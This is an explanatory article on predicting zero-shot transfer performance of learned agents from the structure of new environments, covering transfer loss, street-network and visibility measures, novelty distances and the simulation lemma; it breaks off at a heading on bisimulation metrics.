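# Predicting where a learned agent will fail from the structure of a new environment

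## What is being predicted, and how a prediction can be tested

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training rather than one a programmer wrote. Racing drones, warehouse robots and driverless cars all rely on learned agents to some degree. Developers usually train an agent in a limited set of places, many of them simulated, then use it elsewhere. It often does worse there, sometimes slightly and sometimes disastrously, and the owner usually finds this out by running it. The question is whether someone with a trained agent and a map of a building or city where it has never worked can predict from the layout, before running it, how well it will do.

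Comparing the plan of a new environment with that of the training environment is sometimes enough to predict a failure. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a drone agent trained on a single racetrack that began with a right turn. On an unfamiliar track, it turned right anyway and crashed. Anyone who compared the two track plans could have guessed this would happen. In another test from the paper, an agent trained on a figure-of-eight track flew the same track with one gate added on the path it already took. The drone cleared the new gate, then lost stability and crashed. Comparing the plans would have given little warning of this crash, because they differed by only one gate and the correct flight path was the same.

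### Policies, contexts and zero-shot transfer

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and it is usually a trained neural network. In reinforcement learning, developers let the agent act, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the network to increase the total reward. In imitation learning, they adjust it until its actions match recorded demonstrations. Zero-shot transfer means using the trained policy in a new environment with no further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a strict definition that also rules out collecting data in the new environment beforehand. They have practical reasons for this. Many agents learn too slowly or too dangerously to train on site, and when the stakes are high, someone has to verify the policy again after every update.

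Calling an environment "new" requires specifying what may change and what stays the same. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the framework usually used for this. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. The contextual version adds a context, a variable that stays fixed during an episode (one run from start to finish) but can differ between episodes. Hallak and colleagues had websites in mind, where a visitor's age, location and device affect how they respond to a page. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the context determines everything about an environment except the available actions, so each context picks out one member of a family of environments. In Procgen, for example, a suite of video games with computer-generated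 levels, the context is the seed number that generates a level, and researchers train agents on 200 levels and test them on the full range.

For a robot that works indoors, the context includes the floor plan. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) lists map topology and wall placement, along with gravity and payload weight, among the contexts that an environment imposes on an agent. It also distinguishes policies that receive the context as an input from policies that don't. A robot that has the floor plan can plan around a dead end that a robot without it has to discover, so the same layout may not be equally hard for both.

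Let J(π, c) be the average score of policy π in the environment with context c. A structural measure is a number s(c) computed from the environment's geometry or connections alone, without running the agent. For an environment in which the agent never trained, a predictor takes s(c), perhaps along with the same measure for the training environments, and returns an estimate of J(π, c).

A good predictor may not exist. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can construct families of environments in which generalizing to a new context is impossible without prior knowledge of it. The context also includes lighting, floor friction and crowds, none of which appear on a floor plan. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a robot policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then in none of 8 when it was rerun from the same starting conditions after somebody had reorganized the lab.

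### Difficulty and structural novelty

Suppose a delivery robot reaches its destination in 95% of runs in the offices where it trained, but in only 60% of runs in a hospital it has never seen. A second robot, with the same network and the same amount of practice, is trained in the hospital itself and succeeds in 65% of runs there. The hospital is therefore a hard place for robots of this kind, and training elsewhere made little difference to the first robot's performance there. Without the second robot for comparison, it would be natural to conclude that the first had lost about a third of its competence because the hospital was unfamiliar.

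The generalization gap is an agent's performance in its training environments minus its performance in the new one, here 95 − 60 = 35 points. The transfer loss is the performance of an agent trained for the new environment minus that of the transferred agent, with both measured in the new environment, here 65 − 60 = 5 points. The two figures fit together:

95 − 60 = (95 − 65) + (65 − 60)

The 30 points in the first bracket are the difference between two agents, each tested in the setting it was trained in, so they reflect how much harder the hospital is than the offices. *Moment Alignment* (2025) restates an inequality from learning theory that has the same form. The inequality bounds a model's error in a new domain by the sum of its error in the old one, the difference between the lowest errors attainable in the two domains, and a term for transfer.

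Difficulty is how poorly agents do in an environment even when they were trained for it. Structural novelty is how far an environment's structure lies from that of the environments an agent was trained in. Difficulty is a property of the environment, at least for a given kind of agent and amount of training, while novelty also depends on the agent's history. *NovelGym* (2024) notes that what is novel for one agent may not be novel for another, and may not matter to the task. This hospital would be less novel to a robot that had trained in other hospitals, but perhaps no less difficult. Novelty can be computed before the agent enters the new environment, whereas transfer loss occurs only once it acts there, so whether novelty predicts transfer loss has to be tested.

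Real agents show both patterns. In *Beyond Specialization* (2026), mazes remained the hardest environment for every navigation policy, including the one trained in mazes. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the opposite pattern by training one agent to fetch a reward from anywhere in a square room and another to fetch it only from the southern quadrant. When the reward was in the north, the first agent succeeded about 98% of the time and the second 23%. The north end of a square room is not inherently difficult, so the shortfall is all transfer loss.

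Researchers mostly report the generalization gap, despite its faults, because it is easy to compute. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, and that the gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the training and test environments. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the gap as an absolute value, so an agent that gains ten points in a new environment gets the same figure as one that loses ten.

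*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, uses wheat to show that a model may do worse on new data simply because that data is harder. A model learns to detect wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is then tested on North American ones. If the wheat in the test fields grows more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on those fields would struggle. Checking for this requires a comparison model trained on the new fields, with as much labeled data as the original model had. This was not feasible for any of the *WILDS* datasets. Where possible, *WILDS* instead uses a comparison model trained on a mixture of old and new data, which may understate how well a model trained only on the new data would do. For robots, the comparison requires a new training run in every new building, which is practical in simulation but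 rarely in a working hospital.

Transfer loss was already a standard metric when Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) applied it to product reviews in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*. They warned that it averages badly over domains of unequal difficulty, so they added a ratio of error rates. In the hospital, the transferred robot fails 40% of the time and the local one 35%, which gives a loss of 5 points and a ratio of about 1.1. In an easy warehouse, failure rates of 7% and 2% would give the same loss but a ratio of 3.5.

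Transfer loss also depends on how good the local agent is. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar measure called regret, which is the best possible score in an environment minus the agent's score. Since the best possible score is seldom known, the paper uses the score of a second trained agent instead. In a maze with no route to the goal, both agents fail and the regret is correctly zero, because no amount of local training would have helped. But the regret also comes out low if the second agent learned badly. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a benchmark agent for each of several altered versions of an arcade game. The one trained with some of the enemies removed earned only 14% of the original agent's normal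 reward. Removing enemies should make the game easier, so that agent may have trained poorly, but the low score could also mean that the game didn't get easier. A transferred agent with broad experience may even beat a local one, which makes the transfer loss negative.

Which quantity matters depends on the decision. An owner deciding whether to deploy the robot cares about the 60%, while one deciding whether to pay for retraining cares about the 5 points. Evidence about one quantity is not necessarily evidence about the other. A structural measure might predict success very well across many buildings only because it tracks difficulty, and it would then give the same forecast for every agent, whatever its training. Showing that novelty matters requires either a comparison with a locally trained agent or several agents with different training histories, all run in the same buildings.

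### What a fair test needs

If a researcher uses the number of dead ends on a floor plan to predict a robot's success rate, each building supplies one data point, however many times the robot runs there, because it has only one such number. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested each policy in 40 trials, five in each of eight unseen environments. This is a sensible way to estimate average performance, but it gives only eight observations about which kinds of environment cause failures. With eight observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level; with thirty, it must exceed about 0.36. If a researcher tests ten independent measures on the same eight environments, and none is related to success, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant.

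The test buildings must also be new to both the agent and the predictor: the agent must not have trained in them, and the predictor's author must not have used them to fit it. What the test shows depends on what is withheld. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts how well AI agents do on coding tasks, withholds single responses, whole tasks or an entire benchmark in different experiments. The equivalents here would be single runs, whole buildings and a whole type of building, such as every hospital. Withholding single runs shows only that the predictor can fill in results for buildings it already has data on, which doesn't help someone with a map of a new building. Choosing among candidate measures is also a form of fitting, so that choice needs a separate set of buildings.

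A predictor should also beat simple rules. The easiest to beat is guessing the agent's average success rate in earlier buildings that were new to it. If true success rates are spread evenly between 40% and 80%, guessing 60% every time gives an average error of 10 points, so a predictor with that error does no better. A harder rule to beat uses route length, since the agent has more chances to fail on a longer route. If an elaborate measure of layout adds nothing once route length is in the model, it's probably just an indirect measure of route length.

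Finally, researchers have to choose the outcome they will predict before they see the data. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) points out that two robot trajectories with the same success rate can differ drastically in how often the robot hits things. Narrow corridors might increase collisions while long detours might increase delay, so a researcher who picks the outcome afterward gets several chances at a positive result. Success also needs a precise definition. Three researchers who worked on *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* once watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink as intended, hesitate over the table, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Whether that run succeeded depends on what the task included.

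### What is available before deployment

Without visiting a new environment, one can compute its structural measures from its map alone, and its novelty from that map and the training maps. The agent's own quirks affect the prediction only through its record in earlier environments.

At the next stage there is sensor data but no scores, because somebody has carried the robot's camera through the hospital but the robot hasn't done the job. One can then measure how far the new images are from those in training. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift in the data does not reveal how it affects the model. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to address this by measuring distance inside the policy's own network. They edit photographs of a robot arm's familiar workspace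 to show some change, and their predicted failure rate is the share of edited images that the network represents as unusually far from normal. The effects of such changes are hard to guess by intuition. Moving the table by a few centimeters cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. Majumdar and colleagues also distinguish between ranking conditions from bad to worse and predicting the actual success rate in each. Ranking is enough for deciding where to collect more training data, but an owner with a minimum acceptable success rate needs a prediction of the rate itself.

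Trial runs come last and cost the most. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, reports that near a 50% success rate, ten trials leave a 95% margin of about 30 points either way, and a hundred trials leave about 10. The standard error for ten trials is about 16 points, so a map-based predictor with a typical error of 16 points is about as accurate as ten runs in the building. Such a predictor could be well worth using for a city or a hospital ward, but hardly for a simulated maze. However many trials are run, they measure only the transferred agent, so they can establish the generalization gap, but measuring the transfer loss still requires an agent trained on site.

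## How the structure of an environment is measured

Predicting anything from a map requires turning it into numbers, and there are many ways to do this. In *Entropy and a sub-group of geometric measures of paths*, Yesiltepe, Fernández Velasco and colleagues (2023) calculated 58 measures for each of 45 levels of a mobile game in which people steer a boat through waterways. Most of the measures described the layout, and a few described the task or the weather. Many overlapped, and two weighted combinations accounted for 58% of the variation. Nearly all the measures in use describe how paths connect, how regular their directions are, what is visible from where, or how much room there is to move.

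### How paths connect

The simplest way to represent a layout is as a network of nodes joined by edges. On a street map, the nodes are intersections and dead ends, and the edges are the stretches of street between them. If a hospital floor has four corridors that form a square with corners A, B, C and D, and a fifth that runs from C to a dead end, E, its network has five nodes and five edges.

A node's degree is the number of edges that meet there. C has a degree of 3, E has a degree of 1 and the other nodes each have a degree of 2. Interconnection density is the average degree of the decision points, where a traveler has to choose between ways forward. C is the only decision point on this floor, so the interconnection density is 3, while the average degree of all five nodes is 2. Yesiltepe and colleagues took the measure from O'Neill, who found in 1991 that it correlated at 0.78 with how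 complex people perceived a building's layout to be.

The number of independent loops in a network is the number of edges, minus the number of nodes, plus the number of separate pieces. Here that is 5 − 5 + 1 = 1. If a bed blocks the corridor between A and B, the loop disappears. The robot can still reach every corner, but by only one route. Degrees and loops are easy to count, but they stay the same if a corridor becomes ten times longer or gains a bend.

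Centrality measures describe a node's position in the whole network. Closeness centrality is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of the shortest distances to them. Counting each corridor as one step, C's distances to the other four nodes total 5 and E's total 8, so their closeness values are 4/5 = 0.8 and 4/8 = 0.5. Betweenness centrality is the share of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through a given node. The four nodes other than C form six pairs. The routes from A, B and D to E all pass through C, as does one of the two equally short routes from B to D, so C's betweenness is 3.5/6, or about 0.58, compared with only 0.08 for A.

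Boeing (2026), in *Urban Science Beyond Samples*, calculated the betweenness of every node in the street networks of 10,351 urban areas. For each area, the dataset gives the highest betweenness and a Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly betweenness is distributed across the nodes. A high Gini coefficient means that a few chokepoints carry a large share of the shortest routes. But betweenness gives every pair of nodes equal weight, whereas a robot that only carries samples between two places doesn't travel between the other pairs.

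Integration is similar to closeness but counts turns instead of distance. It comes from space syntax, a field that studies how the layout of buildings and cities relates to how people use them. Bill Hillier and Julienne Hanson set out the field in *The Social Logic of Space* (1984). The analyst covers the map with the smallest set of long, straight sightlines that reaches every public space. Each line becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if their lines cross. The depth of one line from another is the number of turns needed to get there.

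van Nes and Yamu (2021), in *Analysing Linear Spatial Relationships*, work through an imaginary town with 16 lines. From its main street, the depths of the other 15 lines add up to 28, and from one of its dead-end streets they add up to 50. For a network of n lines, the calculation goes as follows:

Mean depth: MD = total depth / (n − 1)

Relative asymmetry: RA = 2(MD − 1) / (n − 2)

Integration = Dₙ / RA

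Relative asymmetry is 0 for a line that crosses every other line and 1 for a line at the end of a single chain. Since large towns tend to have lower values than small ones, the last step compares the result with Dₙ, the relative asymmetry at the tip of a diamond-shaped network of the same size:

Dₙ = 2{n[log₂((n + 2)/3) − 1] + 1} / [(n − 1)(n − 2)]

For 16 lines, Dₙ is 0.251. The dead-end street has a mean depth of 50/15 = 3.33 and a relative asymmetry of 0.333, which gives an integration of 0.75, compared with 2.03 for the main street.

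A street's integration can change while the street stays the same. In van Nes and Yamu's maps of Berlin, the Kurfürstendamm was among the most integrated streets in the western half in 1988. By 2005, with the Wall gone, the center of the network had moved to Friedrichstraße. This change would hardly have affected a car that follows its lane using cameras, but it might have affected a robot that has to find its way across the city without a map. Global measures like integration are therefore more plausible predictors for tasks that involve finding a route than for those that involve following one. Integration also doesn't account for length, so a boulevard and an alley each count as one line.

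### How regular the directions are

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over a set of categories. Orientation entropy applies it to the compass directions of streets. The urban planning researcher Geoff Boeing (2018), in *Urban Spatial Order*, sorted the streets of 100 cities into 36 bins of 10 degrees, counting every street once in each of its two directions. If pᵢ is the share of directions that fall in bin i, the orientation entropy is

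H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In a perfect grid, a quarter of the directions fall in each of four bins, so H = ln 4, or about 1.39. If streets run evenly in every direction, each of the 36 bins holds an equal share and H reaches its maximum of ln 36, or about 3.58.

Now suppose that half of a city's streets form a grid and the other half run evenly in every direction. Each of the four grid bins holds 0.5/4 + 0.5/36 ≈ 0.139 of the total, and each of the other 32 holds 0.5/36 ≈ 0.014. The grid bins contribute about 1.10 to the entropy and the others about 1.90, so H is about 3.00. This is almost three-quarters of the way from a perfect grid to complete disorder, although half the streets are on the grid. Boeing corrects for this by squaring. The order index is

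φ = 1 − [(H − ln 4) / (ln 36 − ln 4)]²

The index equals 1 for a perfect grid and 0 for complete disorder. The mixed city scores 1 − 0.73² ≈ 0.46, close to the true value of one half. Of the 100 cities, Chicago has the highest index, at 0.90, and Charlotte, North Carolina, ties for the lowest, at 0.002.

Driverless taxis have carried passengers in the first five cities below, and Detroit is included for comparison. The figures are Boeing's. The last two columns give the share of nodes that are dead ends and the share that are four-way intersections.

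| City | Order index φ | Entropy H | Dead ends | Four-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.586 | 2.80 | 19% | 17% |
| Las Vegas | 0.542 | 2.87 | 23% | 17% |
| Los Angeles | 0.348 | 3.16 | 17% | 27% |
| Atlanta | 0.315 | 3.20 | 16% | 15% |
| San Francisco | 0.278 | 3.25 | 9% | 45% |
| Detroit | 0.582 | 2.81 | 5% | 48% |

San Francisco has the lowest order index of the five taxi cities, yet it has by far the largest share of four-way intersections and the fewest dead ends. Its index is low because the index measures how closely a city follows a single grid, and San Francisco has several grids at angles to one another. Buenos Aires is a more extreme case, scoring only 0.15 although 58% of its nodes are four-way intersections, the highest share in the sample.

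In an extreme case, a city could have nine equal districts, each a perfect grid turned 10 degrees from the one before. Together their streets would fill all 36 bins evenly, giving an order index of 0, the same as for a city whose streets run at random. A car in the first city would meet only right-angled crossings, apart from a few junctions where districts meet, while a car in the second might meet crossings at any angle. The two cities would therefore be very different for an agent that only has to handle one junction at a time.

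The bins cause a smaller problem. Boeing centers them on the compass points, so a grid that runs due north is unaffected, but a grid turned by exactly 5 degrees lies on the edges between bins. If its streets vary slightly in direction, each direction splits between two bins, and the index falls from 1 to 0.90.

Orientation entropy also does not measure how the streets connect. In *A Navigability Entropy Model for Street Networks*, Corcoran and Lewis propose an alternative based on navigation. Their model traveler knows the direction of the destination and always takes the street that points most nearly toward it. The entropy is the share of steps at which this rule leads off the shortest route. On a small, perfect grid it is 0, because every street that points toward the destination is also on a shortest route. On a similar network with several dead ends it is about 0.32, because the rule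 sometimes leads into one of them. The calculation uses a kind of agent, but that agent follows a fixed rule that needs only the map, so the entropy is still a structural measure.

### What is visible from where

The isovist of a point is the region visible from it. In an empty rectangular room, the isovist is the whole room from every point. In a building with corners and columns, its shape changes as one moves. *Strategies to Evaluate the Visibility Along an Indoor Path* (Grasso, Verbree and colleagues, 2017) lists the properties of isovists that Michael Benedikt derived in 1979, which include area, perimeter, circularity, and the variance of the distances from the point to the isovist's edge. It also suggests comparing the length of the clear view along a path with the traveler's stopping distance. By that standard, a blind corner may be harmless for a slow delivery robot but dangerous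 for a fast drone.

An isovist describes one spot. *From isovists to visibility graphs* (Turner, Doxa and colleagues, 2001) describes a whole building with a visibility graph, which covers the floor with a regular grid of points, usually about a meter apart, and joins every pair that has a clear line of sight between them. In computational geometry, the same name refers to a sparser network of only the corners of obstacles.

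This floor plan is small enough to measure by hand. A corridor runs east through squares A to D, turns north through E and F, and ends at G. The # signs are walls.

```
#  #  #  F  G
#  #  #  E  #
A  B  C  D  #
```

The graph has a point at the center of each square and an edge between any two points joined by a clear sightline. A sightline is blocked if it touches even a corner of the wall. A, B, C and D lie in a straight line, which gives six mutually visible pairs. D, E and F give three more, and F and G give one. The graph therefore has 10 of 21 possible edges. Depth is now the number of sightlines a traveler has to follow between two points, and integration is calculated from it with the same formulas as before.

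| Point | Points visible | Mean depth | Integration | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (each) | 3 | 1.67 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| D | 5 | 1.17 | 5.09 | 0.40 |
| E | 2 | 1.67 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| F | 3 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.33 |
| G | 1 | 2.33 | 0.64 | undefined |

The last column is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of points visible from a given point that are also visible from each other. B, C and D are visible from A and from one another, so A's coefficient is 1. Five points are visible from D, making ten pairs, but only four pairs are mutually visible, so D's coefficient is 0.4. Turner and colleagues point out that where the value is low, moving in any direction means losing sight of something. Such places are generally corners and junctions, where a traveler must decide which way to go.

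Intelligibility is the correlation, across all the points in a layout, between the number of points visible from each one (its connectivity) and its integration. When it is high, the view from a place is a good guide to how central that place is in the whole building. In the corridor above it is 0.87. The correlation is imperfect partly because fewer points are visible from E than from A, although the two are equally integrated. A building with large rooms at the ends of winding passages would score much lower, because the places with the widest views would be among the most remote. Yesiltepe and colleagues chose three groups of layouts for their game, with intelligibility of 0.8 to 0.85, about 0.5, and 0.15 to 0.2.

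Visibility depends on the height of the sightlines. Turner and colleagues analyze Mies van der Rohe's Barcelona Pavilion at eye level and at floor level. Points on opposite sides of the pool are connected at eye level but not at floor level, because nobody can walk across the water. The most central part of the building also differs between the two analyses. For a robot, the equivalent choice is between what its sensors can detect and where its wheels can go, which may differ a great deal in a building with glass partitions. A visibility graph also leaves out what things look like. Two identical white corridors have the same graph as two corridors with different murals, but a robot that navigates by camera is much more likely to get lost in the white ones.

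### How much room there is along a route

A corridor that counts as an edge in a network can still be too narrow for the robot. Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, developed five measures of how tight a route is. They applied them to BARN, a set of 300 simulated obstacle courses, each on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. They enlarged the obstacles to allow for the robot's size, so that they could treat the robot as a single point, then planned a route across each course and took measurements at every cell along it. The first four figures below are averages over the route. Dispersion is a count, and the other three are in cells.

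| Measure | Definition | Mean (standard deviation) in BARN |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to closest obstacle | Distance to the nearest occupied cell | 2.37 (0.93) |
| Average visibility | Average distance to an obstacle in eight directions | 4.42 (1.64) |
| Dispersion | Number of changes between blocked and open in a sweep of 16 directions, up to a set range | 4.35 (0.89) |
| Characteristic dimension | Clear distance along the tightest of eight lines through the cell | 4.05 (2.66) |
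| Tortuosity | Length of the route divided by the straight-line distance from start to end | 1.21 (0.14) |

Suppose the robot is in the middle of a long corridor, with walls 2 cells away on either side and each end 20 cells away. The diagonals meet the walls after about 2.8 cells, so average visibility is (2 × 20 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 2.8)/8, or about 6.9 cells. Average visibility is the same in the middle of a square room with walls nearly 6 cells away on every side, but the robot can turn around much more easily there. The characteristic dimension distinguishes the two places because it is 4 cells in the corridor and more than 11 in the room.

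Dispersion is roughly a count of gaps. If the sweep alternates between blocked and open four times, the robot has two separate openings to consider. A route that goes 3 meters along one corridor and then 4 meters along another at right angles to it is 7 meters long, but the straight-line distance is 5 meters, so its tortuosity is 7/5, or 1.4.

These measures are closer to the robot's experience than anything computed from a street network, but their values depend on the route the robot takes through a building. Averaging along the route can also hide a place where the robot gets stuck. If the clearance is 3 cells at nineteen points and zero at the twentieth, the average is still 2.85. The minimum would be more informative in that case, though it would give the same value to a route with one pinch point and a route with ten. The measures also assume that obstacles stay still, so an empty ward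 and a crowded one can have identical scores.

### Scale and boundaries

Calculating any of these measures requires deciding how finely to divide the map and where it ends. For instance, two divided highways cross at four points on a detailed map, but a driver experiences these as one junction. Boeing's dataset therefore includes two intersection counts, one as mapped and one with points less than 10 meters apart merged.

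In a visibility graph, integration depends on how closely the points are spaced, even though the formula is meant to correct for the size of the network. Hillier and Hanson designed it for networks of streets and rooms, where each node has few connections. For a spot with a mean depth of exactly 2, the formulas above give an integration of 4.4 with 125 points on the floor and 8.4 with 2,000 points on the same floor. *Upper bound projection and Stochastic isovists* (2022) reports the integration of four fixed spots in a test layout as the number of points increased from 125 to 2,000. The values kept changing, but their ranking never did, and the ratios between them varied by at most 6.5%. Integration is thus a reasonable way to compare places within one building. To compare buildings, the paper recommends using the same number of points in each, and at least 500.

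The position of the boundary can matter just as much. If the map of the hospital floor described earlier leaves out corner D because it belongs to another department, the remaining corridors form a single line from A to E. The number of loops drops from one to zero, and the betweenness of B rises from 0.17 to 0.67. Van Nes and Yamu describe a related edge effect, in which streets near the edge of a map appear poorly integrated because the map leaves out whatever they connect to beyond it.

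There is no agreed way to draw the boundary of a city, as Corcoran and Lewis note. The order indices above mostly follow municipal limits, while the 2026 dataset uses the outlines of continuous built-up areas, so figures from the two shouldn't be mixed. Both boundaries may be wrong for a driverless taxi service. Seattle has an order index of 0.72 because most of it lies on a single north–south grid. Its downtown streets are rotated by 32 and 49 degrees, but there are too few of them to affect the index much. If a company launched a service only in downtown Seattle, the citywide index would mostly reflect streets its cars never used. The sensible boundary is the area where the agent will work. The company knows that area, but published tables of cities usually don't include it.

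### From a measure of one place to a measure of novelty

Everything so far describes a single environment, which may be enough to estimate difficulty. Measuring structural novelty requires comparing the new environment with those the agent trained in. Suppose a company has trained a driving agent in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta and San Francisco, and wants to know how novel Detroit would be.

The simplest method is to count standard deviations from the training average. The four training cities have an average order index of 0.382, with a standard deviation of 0.139. Detroit's index is 0.582, so it is (0.582 − 0.382)/0.139 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations above the average. By the same method, the right-angled route with a tortuosity of 1.4 is also about 1.4 standard deviations above the average for BARN. With only four training cities, however, the standard deviation is a very rough estimate.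 The average can also be a poor summary of the training set. If an agent trained on equal numbers of perfect grids and highly irregular street networks, a city halfway between them would have exactly the average index and a novelty score of zero, even though the agent had never trained on a city like it.

Measuring the distance to the nearest training environment avoids this problem, but if the distance is based on a single measure, a new environment can seem familiar even when its layout is very different. By order index, Detroit's nearest neighbor is Phoenix, and the two differ by only 0.004. But 19% of the nodes in Phoenix are dead ends, compared with 5% in Detroit.

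Using several measures at once helps. Dividing each measure by its standard deviation among the training cities puts them all on comparable scales, and the difference between two cities is then the straight-line distance between their values. With order index and dead ends together, Detroit is 3.0 units from Phoenix and 2.3 from San Francisco, which becomes its nearest neighbor. Adding one measure has changed both how novel Detroit appears and which city it most resembles, so it would be easy to keep adding measures until the answer looked right.

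Boeing grouped the 100 cities in a similar way, using order index, average degree, median street length and circuity (how much longer streets are than the straight lines between their ends). This put Phoenix with Los Angeles and Las Vegas, San Francisco with Washington and Buenos Aires, and Charlotte with Moscow, Warsaw and Pyongyang. The street geometry may justify that last group, but a driving agent trained in America would still encounter much in Pyongyang that is new to it. Many measures are also correlated. Order index and the share of four-way intersections have a correlation of 0.63 across the 100 cities, so a distance that includes both partly counts the same difference twice. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical variant, corrects for this but requires enough training environments to estimate the correlations.

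Summary numbers discard most of the information in a map. One alternative is to compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the values in one distribution must move to match the other. Suppose half the corridors in the training building are 1 meter wide and half are 3 meters wide, while every corridor in the new building is 2 meters wide. The average widths are the same, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 meter because every corridor in the training building would have to become 1 meter wider or narrower. Applied to street directions, the Wasserstein distance also distinguishes a grid from the same grid turned by 20 degrees, even though the two have the same entropy. Whether that distinction is useful depends on the agent. The rotation might matter to a car that gets dazzled by the evening sun, but not to one that steers by laser. A distribution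 of widths still omits where each corridor leads.

A similarity kernel turns a distance d into a score between 0 and 1. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Researchers can then add up the scores over all the training environments, so that several fairly similar cities count for more than one. The result depends heavily on ℓ. At a distance of 2.3, Detroit's similarity to San Francisco is about 0.07 if ℓ is 1 and about 0.75 if ℓ is 3. The map doesn't determine the right value, so researchers have to fit ℓ to the results of agents they have already transferred. Other kernels skip the summary measures and compare two networks directly, for example by counting the small patterns of nodes and edges that they share.

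All these distances and similarities are the same in both directions, but transfer loss often isn't. The agent that Déletang and colleagues trained at one end of a room mostly failed at the other, whereas an agent trained all over the room should succeed at either end. A novelty score can account for this by measuring how much of the new environment the training set covers and ignoring any parts of the training set that the new environment lacks. Distance to the nearest training environment does this to some extent, because adding training environments can't increase it unless the scale also changes.

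Finally, researchers can train a neural network to convert each map into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure novelty as the distance between embeddings. The network might pick up features that nobody has thought to define, but it needs many maps to learn from, and the distances depend on its training task. A network trained to reconstruct street maps will place two cities close together when their maps look alike, even if the remaining differences affect driving. Distances from a network trained to predict how well agents transfer should be more relevant, but that network is a fitted predictor, so researchers need to test it on cities it wasn't trained on.

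## What theory says about distance and transfer

Measuring the novelty of an environment is useful only if agents lose little performance in environments close to those they trained in. The simulation lemma, a theorem in reinforcement learning theory, guarantees this, but the guarantee is almost useless when the floor plan changes.

### The simulation lemma

The same policy can run in two environments that share states and actions, such as a hospital floor before and after refurbishment. Its value in each environment is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the value is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

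Suppose the rewards in the two environments differ by at most ε at any state, and the transition probabilities by at most δ in total variation. Total variation is the share of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the command to go forward works 98% of the time on the old floor and 97% on the new one, and the robot otherwise stays where it is, the total variation is 0.01.

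Let Δ be the largest difference in the policy's value at any state. The immediate reward contributes at most ε. One step later, a share δ of the probability may have gone to different states, whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). And even if the robot lands in the same state on both floors, its value from there on may differ by up to Δ. Discounting the last two contributions by one step gives

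Δ ≤ ε + γδ/(1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

With identical rewards, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99. The value can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced part of the problem to the proof. It allows another 1% of the probability to go astray at every step, forever, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. By keeping track of how much was still on course, they obtained a smaller bound:

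Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

In the example this is about 50. No bound based only on ε, δ and γ can be lower, because Lobel and Parr also constructed a pair of environments that reaches it. In one, the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step. The other is the same, except that at each step the agent has a 1% chance of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave, as a wheeled robot might if it fell down an open stairwell. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from changing how models are trained, since sharper analysis won't help.

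These bounds compare one policy's performance on two floors, so they limit the generalization gap. The transfer loss, which compares the transferred policy with the best policy for the new floor, can be twice as large, because the transferred policy may do worse on the new floor than on the old one while the best policy for the new floor may do better there than on the old. Doubling Lobel and Parr's bound brings it back to 99.5.

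Kearns and Singh developed the lemma to study exploration, where it was more useful because the second environment is the agent's own approximate model of the first. Collecting more data makes that model more accurate, but it wouldn't reduce the difference between two buildings.

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) uses a version of the bound for episodes of fixed length. If an episode lasts H steps and its total reward is at most 1, the value changes by at most H(ε + δ). When the only reward is 1 for reaching the destination, the value is the success rate. For this bound to guarantee that a robot's success rate changes by no more than 5 percentage points over a 100-step trip, the transition probabilities would have to match to within 0.0005 at every position. It is hard to see how anyone could establish this for a building the robot has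 never entered.

Walls are an even bigger problem. Total variation depends only on how much two distributions overlap. Where the robot used to move forward one cell, a new wall leaves it standing still, so the old and new distributions don't overlap at all and δ is 1. Because δ is the largest difference anywhere, one new wall makes the bound useless for the whole floor, even if the robot never goes near that wall.

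### Bisimulation metrics

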